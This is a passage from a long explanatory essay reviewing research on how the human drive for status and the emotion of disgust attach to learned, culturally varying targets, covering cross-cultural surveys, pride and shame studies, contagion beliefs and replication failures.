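Dominance is far older. When two animals meet over food, each can either fight for all of it or settle for a share. If both fight, both risk injury, so they do better with a rule that decides beforehand which one backs down. The rule can depend on size, the result of their last fight, or even something arbitrary, such as who arrived first. Game theorists have shown that natural selection can favour such rules, and this is a standard explanation of why so many species, from chickens to chimpanzees, have pecking orders.

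Human groups also restrain bullies. Contemporary hunter-gatherers criticise and ridicule them, and in extreme cases expel or kill them. Weapons and language make this easier, since several weak people can plan an ambush. But Zeng and colleagues argue that dominance still matters. Infants of six to ten months expect a larger character to get its way over a smaller one. Prestige can also turn into dominance when an admired leader gains enough loyal followers to punish people who disobey.

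The marks of prestige probably vary more between cultures than the marks of dominance do. A crude innate detector could pick up size or an angry face, but not skill at growing yams, so a child has to learn from other people that this skill counts.

### What fourteen nations agree on

Buss and colleagues concluded that what cultures admire is much less varied than the ethnographic cases might suggest. Between 1994 and 2011 they collected ratings from 2,751 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, Eritrea, Estonia, Germany, Guam, Japan, South Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia, the United States and Zimbabwe. The samples ranged from 84 people in Poland to 505 in the United States, and most participants were in their early twenties.

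The participants rated up to 240 acts, traits and events, such as "being a hard worker" or "being known as a thief". They judged how much each would change a person's status and reputation among their peers, from −4 (greatly decrease) to +4 (greatly increase), once for a man and once for a woman. Being a trusted group member had the highest average rating (3.05), followed by being intelligent (2.96) and getting into a prestigious university (2.95). The lowest were being known as a thief (−3.30), being dirty (−2.96) and being stupid (−2.71).

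Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*, used the same data to measure how well the countries agreed. They averaged the ratings of each item within each country and correlated every country's list with every other's. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 and averaged about 0.9. The highest was between Guam and the United States, and the lowest was between Germany and Romania, for men's status. The Romanian participants were Roma and about ten years older than the average participant. Their ratings of men's status agreed least with the rest, though their average correlation with the other countries was still about 0.84.

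An average of 0.9 sounds like near-unanimity, but the make-up of the list helps to produce it. The participants judged that 123 of the 240 items raise status and 117 lower it. Any two countries that agree that kindness is good and theft is bad will get a high correlation, even if they disagree about which good things are best. Suppose both countries give the good items an average of +1.5 and the bad ones −1.5, that scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.7, and that the countries agree about nothing else. The correlation would be

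1.5² / (1.5² + 0.7²) = 2.25 / 2.74 ≈ 0.82

To get from 0.82 to 0.89, the countries would need a correlation of only about 0.4 within the good items and within the bad ones. These spreads are made up, and the true agreement within each half may well be higher. But the headline figure doesn't measure how far people in Eritrea and Estonia agree about which admirable things are most admirable, and people's ambitions vary mostly in that way.

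*The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that Americans' and Indians' average shame ratings correlated at 0.72 across 75 scenarios, which ranged from appropriate to disgraceful behaviour. The correlation was 0.58 within the 25 appropriate scenarios, 0.43 within the mildly disgraceful ones and 0.43 within the disgraceful ones. So the two countries' ratings still agreed to some extent within each group of similar scenarios, but a good deal less than across all 75.

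Buss and colleagues report the clearest exceptions between men and women. Being a virgin raised a woman's status and lowered a man's, and so did having a spouse who earns more. Drinking more than one's peers slightly raised a man's status and badly hurt a woman's. The largest differences came from "acting masculine" and "acting feminine", each of which helped one sex and harmed the other. Most other differences were small, and some that the researchers had predicted didn't appear. For example, they expected a good income to matter more for men's status but found no real difference. Hunting ability did show a difference. If people learn what to seek status from, these exceptions mean that a brother and sister with the same drive, in the same house, may get approval for different things.

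The list also limits what the study can show. It began with 175 items nominated by American undergraduates, and collaborators elsewhere added more. A Chinese colleague, for instance, suggested asking about the birth of a son. But the list still left out some local sources of status, such as growing an enormous yam. Participants of student age rated getting into a prestigious university highly, which is perhaps unsurprising.

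Buss and colleagues acknowledge that how much cultures agree about what earns status depends on how abstractly one describes the achievement. Canadians admire hockey players and Europeans admire footballers, but both admire athletes. One culture may prize hunting and another a medical degree, but both reward people who can provide something that others want. Status markers that look universal in abstract terms almost all stop looking universal when we describe them concretely enough.

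### Does it pay to be feared?

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, used the same ratings to test prestige against dominance. They asked 515 Americans to rate what each of the 240 items revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others, and ability and willingness to harm them. They then checked which of these four ratings best predicted each item's effect on status in the 14 countries.

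When each rating was analysed separately, a greater ability to harm others went with higher status. But many people who can do harm can also do good, such as a strong man who defends his group. In a model that included all four ratings, the ability to help and the willingness to help both predicted status well, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm had an effect of only 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and the effect for women could easily have been zero. Willingness to harm had no reliable effect for either sex.

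In *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021) objected that the four ratings overlap too much. When several predictors rise and fall together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the estimates can be misleading. Durkee and colleagues replied in *Status foundations* with new analyses that handled the overlap in different ways, and again found that providing benefits mattered more.

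Even if they are right about the statistics, the wording of the question favours prestige, because participants judged a person's "status and reputation" in the eyes of that person's peers. A man whom everyone obeys but despises would score low on that question and still get the best seat. The result is therefore good evidence that people don't admire someone merely for being able to hurt them, but it is little evidence about whether anyone wants to be feared. Byrnes has suggested that people have two separate innate drives, one to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and these ratings are compatible with that.

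### Do pride and shame follow the audience?

A community's values can shape what its members seek status through only if they come to care about those values. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues have tested whether they do by studying pride and shame. Their theory treats pride as a forecast of how much others would value you for doing something. A forager choosing what to hunt, for example, should consider both the meat and the admiration he would gain from a difficult catch. If his pride were too weak, he would pass up chances to impress people, and if it were too strong, he would waste effort on feats nobody cared about. Shame should likewise match how much others would disapprove of an act.

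The researchers ask one group of people to rate how positively they would view someone of their own sex who, for example, "has many skills" or "is generous with others". They ask a second group from the same community how proud they would be if the same things were true of themselves, and then compare the two sets of averages. Because different people give the two kinds of rating, nobody can make them match by trying to be consistent.

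They first tried this in 16 countries, most of them rich and industrial. Pride closely followed the local audience's ratings (average correlation 0.82) and followed foreign audiences' ratings almost as closely (0.75). Happiness, excitement and amusement didn't follow the ratings in this way. But people in these countries watch many of the same films and share many norms, so the similarity might have come from contact. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 567 people in ten small communities, including forager-farmers in Nicaragua, herders in Tuva in Siberia, and fishing villages in Mauritius and Japan (*Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, 2018).

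Within these communities, the average correlation between pride and local valuation was 0.66. The correlations ranged from 0.36, in Tuva and among Japanese farmers, to 0.92 in Enugu, Nigeria, and six of the ten were statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only ten scenarios, so it is imprecise. A correlation of 0.36, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.81.

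Agreement between communities was much weaker. Pride in one community had an average correlation of 0.29 with valuation in the others, and 19 of the 90 pairings were negative. The lowest was −0.62, between the pride of Japanese farmers and the valuations of people in Enugu, Nigeria. What made the farmers proudest tended to be what the Nigerians valued less. Some of this may reflect age, since the farmers were 68 on average and the Nigerians 34. But in Cotopaxi, in the Ecuadorian Andes, people's pride correlated more strongly with the valuations of Japanese fishing communities (0.86) than with those of their own neighbours (0.64).

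Sznycer and colleagues emphasise that the average is positive, which would be surprising if cultures chose what to admire at random. That is fair, but the scenarios were worded to remove cultural detail. Participants read "you have many skills", with no mention of specific skills such as baking or flying a plane. This wording helps test whether pride works the same way everywhere, but it also hides the differences between hockey and yams. Communities that disagree even about statements this general would presumably disagree more about specific achievements.

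Shame gave a stronger result. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, put 12 discreditable scenarios, such as stealing from the community or being lazy, to 899 people in 15 small communities. The average local correlation was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.69. Shame also followed the judgements of foreign audiences. Communities that were close together, or had similar languages or religions, didn't agree noticeably more than others, which is evidence against their having simply borrowed standards from one another. The two studies suggest that communities agree more about what is disgraceful than about what is admirable. Nearly all the communities in the pride study also took part in the shame study, but the scenarios differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. This pattern would fit with almost everyone avoiding a reputation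 for theft while different people try to excel at very different things.

The basic finding seems solid. In *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020) repeated the earlier pride and shame experiments, and both replications met criteria for success that they had publicly set in advance. Durkee and colleagues also found that Americans' pride and shame closely followed the effects on status in the 14-nation data, with pride more sensitive to gains and shame to losses. But they asked only Americans how they would feel. Because ratings were similar across all 14 countries, feelings that matched the American ratings were bound to match the others fairly well.

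It is less clear what the finding means. The people who rate their own pride belong to the same community as the audience and have mostly grown up with the same values. A woman who values generosity will admire it in others and feel proud of it in herself, even if her pride has nothing to do with what her neighbours think. The averages would therefore match even if pride followed only people's own standards. The comparison with happiness doesn't rule this out, because happiness needn't follow anyone's standards. A better test would be to study people who privately disagree with their neighbours, or to follow migrants between communities and see whether their pride changes with their audience.

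All of these experiments also ask people to imagine an act, described with very little context, and predict a feeling. *How pride works*, a further study in the United States and India, deliberately describes its 25 achievements "in skeletal form" so that circumstances don't complicate the answers. Durkee and colleagues reasonably defend the use of predictions by arguing that pride has to work in advance if it is to guide choices. But someone may say that he would be very proud of being generous and still spend his weekends polishing his car. To find out what his desire for status has attached to, one would have to look at how he spends his time and money.

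### Is status itself what people want?

The evidence so far supports a drive that makes people care about what those around them value, but it doesn't show exactly what the drive aims at. People may have an innate desire for status itself and learn only what counts as status where they live. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, argued for something like this in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*.

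The title refers to a familiar comparison in AI safety. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, but people don't want to spread their genes as widely as possible. They want sex, among other things, and they invented condoms to have it without conceiving. Some writers take this as a warning that a training process may produce a mind that wants something quite different from what the process selected for. A stronger version of the argument is that evolution could never have made people want to spread their genes, because it can only attach desire to things close to the senses, such as sweetness.

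Tyre offers status as a counterexample to the stronger version. Its markers range from money to military success to scientific citations, yet people recognise them and make decades-long plans to acquire them. Tyre contrasts this with male sexual desire, which responds to visible signs of health and fertility. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her any less attractive. Status seems to have no such list of visible features. People even compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. So evolution somehow connected an abstract, learned concept to human motivation and planning, and the connection survived the move from foraging bands to modern cities.

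Tyre raised the main objection in a footnote to the essay. Perhaps the drive only seems to have hit its target because we defined status as whatever people compete for. A reviewer supported the objection with an example from other primates. In some species, grooming is a mark of rank, but learning this didn't make the reviewer want to be groomed. If people wanted status in general, one might expect the reviewer to have felt at least some interest. People want human status, and we formed that concept by watching what humans want.

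Other readers complained that "status" can explain any behavior after the fact. If a man spends the evening with friends, he is improving his standing among them, and if he works late, he is after a promotion. A defender replied that the idea still rules out a lot, because most things he could do that evening wouldn't improve his standing. That is true, but modest as a prediction. People also put enormous effort into video-game characters and following distant celebrities. Someone who believes in a desire for status can count these activities as status-seeking or as misfires of the drive, but needs to say which before looking at the data.

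Another commenter thought the essay ran together four different things:

- wanting something because of what you understand about the world, and not just because of how it looks or tastes
- consciously planning for years to get it
- having one purpose that ties together everything you do in that part of life
- having a purpose that exactly matches something we could define without first looking at what people want.

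Tyre's examples are good evidence for the first two. The commenter pointed out that people also plan for years to have children, so status is not unusual in this respect. The third seems doubtful for most people, because they have a collection of wishes loosely related to status. Nobody has tested the fourth, because nobody has defined status precisely enough. Tyre later called the original essay badly written and defended only the narrower claim that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept a long-term goal.

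Byrnes denies that genes specify even the concept of status. He argues that the innate part is Approval Reward, the reward for sensing that someone feels good when thinking about you. It starts in face-to-face meetings and spreads to similar situations, including praise on a forum from someone you have never seen. It relies on the brain using its own feelings to recognise the same feelings in others. The brain has no similar way to recognise "I have many descendants", so Byrnes doesn't think the desire for status shows that evolution could have made people want many descendants too.

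He also questions whether status-seekers need a single concept of status. A caveman's language and culture might treat eating meat and eating vegetables as separate activities, as ours treat eating and dancing. He could still plan skilfully to do each when hungry without noticing what they have in common. The boy who longed for the popular table and for film stardom may likewise have had no concept that covered both. Tyre thinks people steer towards prestige too reliably to lack such a concept, but Byrnes replies that a common reward would make their behaviour look just as consistent from outside.

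Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, goes further and doubts that a special status drive is needed to explain most of this. He derives much of the desire for status from a general drive for what researchers call empowerment, which means, roughly, control over one's future surroundings. In the simplest case, where every sequence of actions has a certain result,

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes you could bring about)

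Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. A prisoner whose cell looks the same whatever he does has an empowerment of log₂ 1, or zero, while someone who could bring about any of eight outcomes has log₂ 8, or three. High status greatly increases the number of outcomes, because other people will carry out your wishes. A brain that valued control for its own sake could therefore learn to value status in any culture. Yams would be attractive on Pohnpei because they can help a man gain a high title, which lets him get more done. Byrnes disagrees and thinks genes build in a specific social drive, stronger in some people than in others, which works alongside this sort of learning.

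### How to tell these views apart

In ordinary life, admiration, rank and influence tend to come together, so most observations fit all three views. The pride studies do too, because a person who wanted any of the three would benefit from noticing what the neighbours value. To tell the views apart, we need cases where someone gets admiration, rank or influence without the other two.

| What is on offer | If people want status itself (Tyre) | If the reward is being liked or admired (Byrnes) | If people want control (Cannell) |
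|---|---|---|---|
| Warm admiration that brings neither rank nor influence | Little appeal | Strong appeal | Little appeal |
| High rank that leaves everyone else cold | Strong appeal | Little appeal | Appeal only if the rank brings influence |
| Great influence that nobody knows about | Little appeal | Little appeal | Strong appeal |

The case in the first row is the easiest to find in real life. One example is the pleasure of being secretly admired by a film star. Byrnes also worries that people may become addicted to flattering digital friends. If people kept seeking compliments from a chatbot that they knew could do nothing for their standing, both Tyre and Cannell would find this hard to explain. It would fit the idea that an imitation of a pleased person can trigger an innate reward.

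Such cases aren't decisive, because someone who values control might have learned that admiration usually leads to it, and might enjoy the film star's regard out of habit. Researchers could test whether the appeal lasts by setting up a new online community in which some members get friendly praise, some get a high rank that nobody comments on, and some get the power to change the rules without anyone knowing. The results would favour Byrnes if only the praised members were still keen after several months, and Cannell if the secret rule-makers were the keenest. The experiment would need many people, since individuals surely differ and some may want all three.

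Tyre's and Byrnes's accounts are harder to tell apart on whether a single concept guides the behaviour. Suppose we tell the footballer who has moved to a devout town that people there admire fasting. If he wants status itself, he should change his plans as soon as he believes us. If he wants to be liked or admired, he may first need to experience some approval for fasting. But in Byrnes's model he can also imagine the neighbours' approval, which gives him a small reward straight away, so a quick change of plans wouldn't show which account is right.

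A more informative test would be whether success in one field reduces the wish for success in another. If a man has a single goal of high status, winning a seat in parliament should make him care less about his place in the local football team, because he already has plenty of what he wanted. If he has several separate wishes, each formed by its own history of approval, he might mind being left out of the team as much as before. Researchers would still have to define status beforehand, for instance by recording whom people in the town listen to and give way to. Otherwise they could always interpret his devotion to football as another way of seeking status.

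For now, Byrnes's view looks the most plausible of the three. It explains why people want admiration even when it brings them no advantage, and it doesn't require genes to locate an abstract concept in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. But most of the support for it comes from everyday examples, and the large surveys weren't designed to distinguish between these theories.

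## What has disgust come to attach to?

Adults in almost every society find faeces disgusting, and most feel the same about corpses and open sores. They disagree about pork, horse meat and locusts. Many also call certain sins disgusting, and some English speakers would use the word for tax fraud. Disgust looks less open-ended than the desire for status, because at least some of its targets recur almost everywhere. But it is unclear how many do, and whether people react to a sin in the same way as they do to faeces.

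The usual explanation for disgust's recurring targets is that they can spread disease. *Early-life experience and disease exposure affect pathogen avoidance behaviour in macaques*, from October 2026, lists faeces, rotten food and decaying corpses as things that disgust people universally, and all of them can carry pathogens (germs and parasites that cause disease). Animals can't see bacteria, so they can only avoid the things that tend to come with them, such as a foul smell or a slimy surface, and natural selection could favour animals that do.

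If that is right, dangers that carry no germs should produce a feeling other than disgust. The editorial *Integrative advances in understanding and treating fears and phobias* describes a test of this by Landová and colleagues, who used 60 short descriptions of threats. Bodily waste and worms mostly aroused disgust, while electricity and car accidents aroused fear. Toxic chemicals aroused fear and anger but not disgust, though a barrel of solvent can be far deadlier than dog mess. This fits an innate bias towards ancient sources of infection. But adults also say "yuck" to children about dog mess and "careful" about solvent, so the participants could have learned the difference.

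People in different countries also largely agree about how to recognise illness. Ackerman, Samore and colleagues (2025), in *I see sick people*, asked 19,217 people in 58 countries to imagine meeting someone during a flu outbreak. Participants ranked sight as the best sense for telling whether the person was ill, followed by hearing, touch, smell and taste, and the order was much the same across countries. They also planned to rely on sight and hearing more than would be expected from how useful they rated those senses, perhaps because both work at a safe distance. Health campaigns might have taught people this in every country, so the agreement doesn't prove that the belief is innate.

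### Babies will eat almost anything

The behaviour of small children is the best reason to doubt that faeces are an innate trigger. In *The child's conception of food*, Rozin, Hammer and colleagues (1986) offered more than 30 items to 54 children aged sixteen months to five years. The items included ordinary food and things that adults reject for various reasons, such as a grasshopper, human hair, washing-up liquid, paper and a leaf. Of the children under two and a half, 55 percent were willing to put imitation faeces in their mouths and 95 percent were willing to put Play-Doh in their mouths.

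Children begin to refuse disgusting objects before they refuse food that has touched one. A researcher told Fatherly, a parenting magazine, that a three-year-old won't eat a cockroach but will drink juice that a cockroach has touched. To reject the juice, the child has to think that something invisible stayed behind. Most studies find that this idea appears at around age four or five, though a few have found the beginnings of it at three.

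Emotion Researcher's *On The Origin of Disgust* adds that newborns don't avoid decayed substances, and that nobody has documented this avoidance or a sensitivity to contamination in other primates. The article also cautions that the usefulness of disgust doesn't show that it evolved. Fire and antibiotics also protect people from microbes, and people invented both.

Late development doesn't by itself show that disgust is learned, since children's second teeth also come late and genes determine when. But *Evolution, development, and the emergence of disgust* (2014) argues that the timing is a problem for the disease theory. If disgust exists to keep pathogens out of the mouth, it should appear when children are most vulnerable to them. Children under five have the highest rates of some food-borne infections, yet this is when they feel the least disgust.

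One reply is that parents avoid disgusting things on their infants' behalf. *The impact of maternal disgust sensitivity from pregnancy until 3 years postpartum* notes that breast milk protects infants and suggests that the mother's heightened disgust does too. This idea fits a January 2026 finding in *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* that parents become less easily disgusted in the long run, but only once they have begun to wean the child. But parents who have begun weaning have also changed more nappies, so this exposure might explain the timing equally well.

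The researcher in Fatherly's interview proposes that children learn disgust at faeces during toilet training, because their parents react to the mess with obvious revulsion. This would fit Byrnes's account of learning, since the child is thinking about faeces when a parent's grimace or angry voice sets off an unpleasant reaction. Parents in every society want their children to stop playing with faeces, so nearly everyone could learn the same disgust without any gene for recognising faeces. We would still need to explain why no society has lost the aversion, and the smell of faeces and the infections they spread are obvious candidates.

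### Honey that a hyena has touched

Besides avoiding disgusting objects, adults often act as if a brief touch from one leaves something permanent behind. Anthropologists named this way of thinking "magical contagion" more than a century ago. Psychologists had tested it mainly in industrial societies, where children hear about germs at school. In *Evidence from hunter-gatherer and subsistence agricultural populations*, Apicella, Rozin and colleagues therefore tested it among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, and among farmers on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu.

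The researchers showed 51 Hadza adults drawings of a pot of honey or boiling meat broth, two foods the Hadza like. In one story, a piece of hyena fell into the pot and somebody took it out. In others, a man coughed over the pot or a lump of arrow poison fell in. Between 88 and 96 percent said they wouldn't eat the food, depending on what it was and what had touched it. The next year, the researchers asked 66 adults about food touched by a bead from a woman's headband, and around 40 percent said they would still eat it. On Tanna, 63 people, including children as young as six, refused yams about 94 percent of the time when the yams had touched blood, chicken faeces or a fly, or had been coughed on.

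Most people also refused the food after contact with the harmless objects. Some Hadza thought the bead was dirty, reasonably, since it came off someone's head. So the 94 percent figure overstates how strongly people believe in contagion. The gap between the bead and the hyena is a better measure, and it is still large.

Nearly everyone who refused the coughed-on honey mentioned getting sick as a reason, and some mentioned tuberculosis. When the hyena had touched the food, three quarters just repeated that there had been hyena in it. Americans respond similarly when a cockroach has touched their drink, and sterilising the cockroach first makes little difference.

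Hyena is a learned target of disgust. Before seeing any drawings, more than half of the Hadza had named it as a food that disgusted them. When the researchers asked why they didn't eat it, some said that hyenas eat people. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the Hadza see the hyena itself as contaminated, because it feeds on corpses, and as passing that contamination on to the honey. San hunter-gatherers, who live thousands of miles away, share the aversion.

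The researchers concede that the Hadza and the Tannese may have learned contagion beliefs too. But two such distant societies, with little formal schooling, reason about contact much as Americans do. The simplest reading is that people readily learn, or perhaps innately assume, that disgusting things contaminate whatever they touch, and that each society partly determines which things its members find disgusting.

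### Does disgust keep people healthy?

If disgust evolved to prevent infection, people who feel it more strongly should get fewer infections. Cepon-Robins, Blackwell and colleagues (2021), in *Pathogen disgust sensitivity protects against infection in a high pathogen environment*, tested this among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They asked 75 people aged 5 to 59, from 28 households in three communities, how disgusting they found various sources of infection. According to the University of Oregon's *UO researchers show how disgust evolved as an emotion*, the team then tested participants' blood and faeces for signs of infection.

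People who were more easily disgusted had lower levels of markers of bacterial or viral infection, but the link with parasitic worms was weaker. In Washington State University's *A healthy sense of disgust can prevent sickness* (2021), Blackwell attributes the weaker link to worm eggs and larvae living in the soil, which people who hunt and grow their own food can hardly avoid. Disgust was lower in the communities that depended most on hunting and small-scale farming, and higher where people bought more of their food and had cleaner water. Being disgusted by a muddy stream doesn't help someone who has to fetch water from it every morning, and the researchers conclude that people adjust their disgust to what they are able to avoid.

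Money could explain some of this even if disgust has no protective effect. A family with piped water and a concrete floor picks up fewer germs, and after a few years in a clean house its members may also find dirt harder to bear. These explanations are hard to separate with only 75 people in 28 households. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* did not find the expected link.

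The idea of adjustment also needs care because it can explain opposite results. In *Disgust and Contamination*, Skolnick and Dzokoto (2013) found that 103 students in Ghana scored higher on disgust than 96 students in the United States, as they had expected, because infectious disease has historically been more common in Ghana. So high disgust in Ghana supports the theory because there is more disease to avoid, and low disgust among the poorer Shuar supports it because disease is too hard to avoid. Both explanations may be true. But disease is often hard to avoid in places where it is common, so a researcher would need to measure both how common it is and how hard it is to avoid before predicting whether disgust will be high or low.

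How much people mind a risk of infection also depends on whose germs they are. Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, asked 42,756 people to think of a close friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy, and to say how comfortable they would be with contact such as drinking from that person's water bottle. The more participants valued the person's welfare, which the researchers measured with choices about money, the more comfortable they were. The correlation was positive in all 61 societies and averaged 0.43. In earlier research, mothers likewise found their own baby's nappies less disgusting than another baby's.

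Differences between societies accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in comfort, which Sun and colleagues note is low compared with other psychological measures. The study's design probably lowered the figure. Participants in each society were thinking of anyone from a best friend to an enemy, so their answers would have varied widely within the society, reducing the share due to differences between societies. The share was 7 percent for greetings such as handshakes and kisses, where local manners presumably matter more.

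### Rotten meat that people enjoy

Decay appears on nearly every list of universally disgusting things, yet many peoples have eaten rotten meat by choice. Speth's *Putrid Meat and Fish in the Eurasian Middle and Upper Paleolithic* describes how hunters and gatherers across the Arctic and subarctic deliberately let meat, fish and fat rot. Food in the far north is high in protein and fat, and fuel is scarce. Bacteria partly digest the food, so people can eat it without cooking. Lactic acid bacteria, which colonise decomposing meat quickly, can also keep it free of pathogens for weeks or months.

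Speth and Morin's *Putrid Meat in the Tropics* argues that people also ate rotting meat in hot climates, where one would expect it to be more dangerous. It also reports no evidence of major botulism outbreaks among Arctic foragers until the 1970s and 1980s, after outsiders had introduced supposedly more sanitary ways of preparing these foods. Science News' *A surprising food may have been a staple* quotes a traveller named Landor, whose companions hauled a large dead rodent into their boat. He thought the smell could kill the strongest of men, but they smacked their lips and told him it was excellent.

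Any single report of people eating rotting meat deserves suspicion, because explorers liked to shock their readers and some wanted to make the people they met seem savage. But the reports come from several continents and span centuries. Traditions of Conflict's *The limits of the proposed 'behavioral immune system'* cites them as evidence against the disease theory and includes the Hadza among its examples. If that example is accurate, the people who refused honey because a hyena had touched it belong to a group that will eat rotting meat.

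People may be born disliking the smell of decay and learn to enjoy it, as adults do with chili, or they may be born without that dislike and may never acquire it if they eat putrid fish from infancy. We can't tell which explanation is right from Landor's story, because it describes adults who had eaten this way all their lives. To find out, somebody would have to watch very young children in such a community when they are first given the food. Western babies don't seem to avoid decay, so the second explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets.

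Speth's account doesn't entirely refute the disease theory. The food he describes was mostly safe, thanks to the right bacteria, and the people who made it could presumably tell safe rot from dangerous rot, as a cheesemaker can. They may have felt disgust at meat that had rotted the wrong way. In that case their disgust still tracked danger, but they had learned from experience which smells signaled it.

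### Why so many taboos fall on meat

In 2003 the anthropologists Daniel Fessler and Carlos David Navarrete compared food taboos in 78 cultures. Meat was by far the most common target, even though people prize it more than most other foods. The University of Bern's *Eating taboos* mentions one exception, that Jains avoid root vegetables as well as meat. The article's other examples are all meats: the Swiss don't eat dogs or cats, and people in English-speaking countries don't eat horses either.

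Fessler and Navarrete's explanation begins with disease. Animals share many of our pathogens, and meat spoils fast, so people should be quick to learn aversions to it. Paul Rozin and April Fallon had already observed in 1987, in an article that PsychTable summarises, that nearly all disgusting objects come from animals. Fessler and Navarrete then describe how one person's aversion could become everyone's rule:

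1. Somebody eats an unfamiliar meat and falls ill, or watches another person gag on it, and comes to find it disgusting.
2. She assumes that it is disgusting to other people too, so she dislikes seeing them eat it and tries to stop them.
3. Once most people avoid the meat, they start to treat avoiding it as right and eating it as wrong.

The first step relies on taste-aversion learning, in which animals and people come to strongly dislike a food that has made them sick. The account predicts that taboos will fall on meat far more often than on grain, but it doesn't predict which meat. That could depend on who happened to fall ill, or on something unrelated to illness, such as which animal the neighbours ate.

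A taboo also needn't involve disgust. Among the Hadza, women, boys and some of the men are forbidden to eat an animal's heart, lungs or kidneys, and people say that anyone who breaks the rule risks sickness or death. The other men eat these parts. Apicella and colleagues give no sign that the women find them revolting, though they do find hyena revolting. In Discover, a researcher describes a forest village where people valued meat above any other food but left a large dead deer unbutchered behind their houses. We can't say whether the deer disgusted them, frightened them or was simply forbidden, because we don't know what they felt.

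A man who grows up in an observant Muslim family and loses his faith at thirty may still feel sick when someone fries bacon. Pork has become a target of his disgust and remains one even though he no longer believes in the rule against eating it. A convert to Islam who loved bacon may follow the rule for the rest of his life and still miss the taste. What each man eats is therefore not a reliable measure of how disgusting he finds pork.

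### From food to sin

Many purity rules forbid acts unrelated to food, such as entering a temple after touching a corpse or having sex in certain ways. The psychologists Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley argue that disgust began as a way of keeping bad things out of the mouth, and that cultures then attached it to other threats to the body and eventually to acts that seemed to degrade the soul or the social order. Haidt later treated purity as one of a few basic moral concerns, each with its own emotion.

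Purity rules resemble contamination in that the amount matters relatively little. For most people, a single drop of urine ruins a glass of juice, and a second drop makes it only slightly worse. Rottman and Young (2019) found that how often someone did something and how bad each case was mattered a great deal when people judged harmful acts, such as violence, but relatively little when they judged sacrilege or deviant sex. If disgust drives the second kind of judgment, we would expect this pattern, because disgust depends largely on whether contact happened at all.

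Moral contamination can also seem literal. In experiments by Carol Nemeroff and Rozin, many Americans were unwilling to wear an evil person's sweater, even after it had been washed. But people also pay high prices for clothes that a film star has worn, without feeling disgust. So the idea that a person's character passes into their clothes may be older or more general than moral disgust.

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which means the two share about 5 percent of their variance. The direction of causation is unclear, and people who react strongly to smells may react strongly to most things.

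Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) think this whole discussion rests on a badly defined word, "purity". Their review, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, found that researchers had used it with about nine different meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. A devout woman who eats fermented shark is pure in the first sense but not the second. Gray and colleagues suspect these meanings are grouped together because researchers file an act under purity when it is wrong but doesn't obviously hurt anybody. A category defined by the absence of obvious harm will contain very different things.

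They propose that moral judgment depends mostly on perceived harm, and that people who condemn an act as impure believe it damages something, such as the soul. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, from November 2025, offers some support. Participants read about someone who went to a crowded festival while ill. The experimenters varied whether they described this as harmful and whether they described it as disgusting. Describing it as harmful made participants treat it much more as a moral matter (η² = 0.34, meaning that the description explained roughly a third of the variation in their answers). Describing it as disgusting had no detectable effect (η² = 0.002). But spreading an infection is obviously harmful, and the result might have been different for an act that isn't, such as wiping a toilet with a flag.

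Even if Gray is right, people still have to decide what counts as harm. An essay from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) objects that the theory only replaces the question of why conservatives care more about purity with the question of why they see harm in burning a flag in private when liberals don't. That objection is fair if we want to explain how drives become attached to particular things. A culture that teaches its members to see damage to the soul is attaching an existing worry to a learned concept, whether that worry is about harm or purity.

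### Does a bitter drink make people stricter?

For about a decade, experiments seemed to show that disgust directly affects moral judgment. In the best-known experiments, psychologists disgusted people with something irrelevant and then asked them to judge a stranger's behaviour. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them to rate how wrong the acts in six short stories were. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly.

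Later work has not supported the effect. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin collected every study of this kind they could find, published or not. Across 50 results, disgusted people judged more harshly than control groups by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11). If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen control about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if disgust had no effect. Tastes and smells produced somewhat larger effects than other methods. But journals tend to publish positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimated average effect fell to −0.01.

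Several laboratories then repeated the drink experiment together. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, pooled 11 samples with 1,137 participants, about twenty times as many as in the original. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Some effects went in the opposite direction from the prediction, and every confidence interval included zero.

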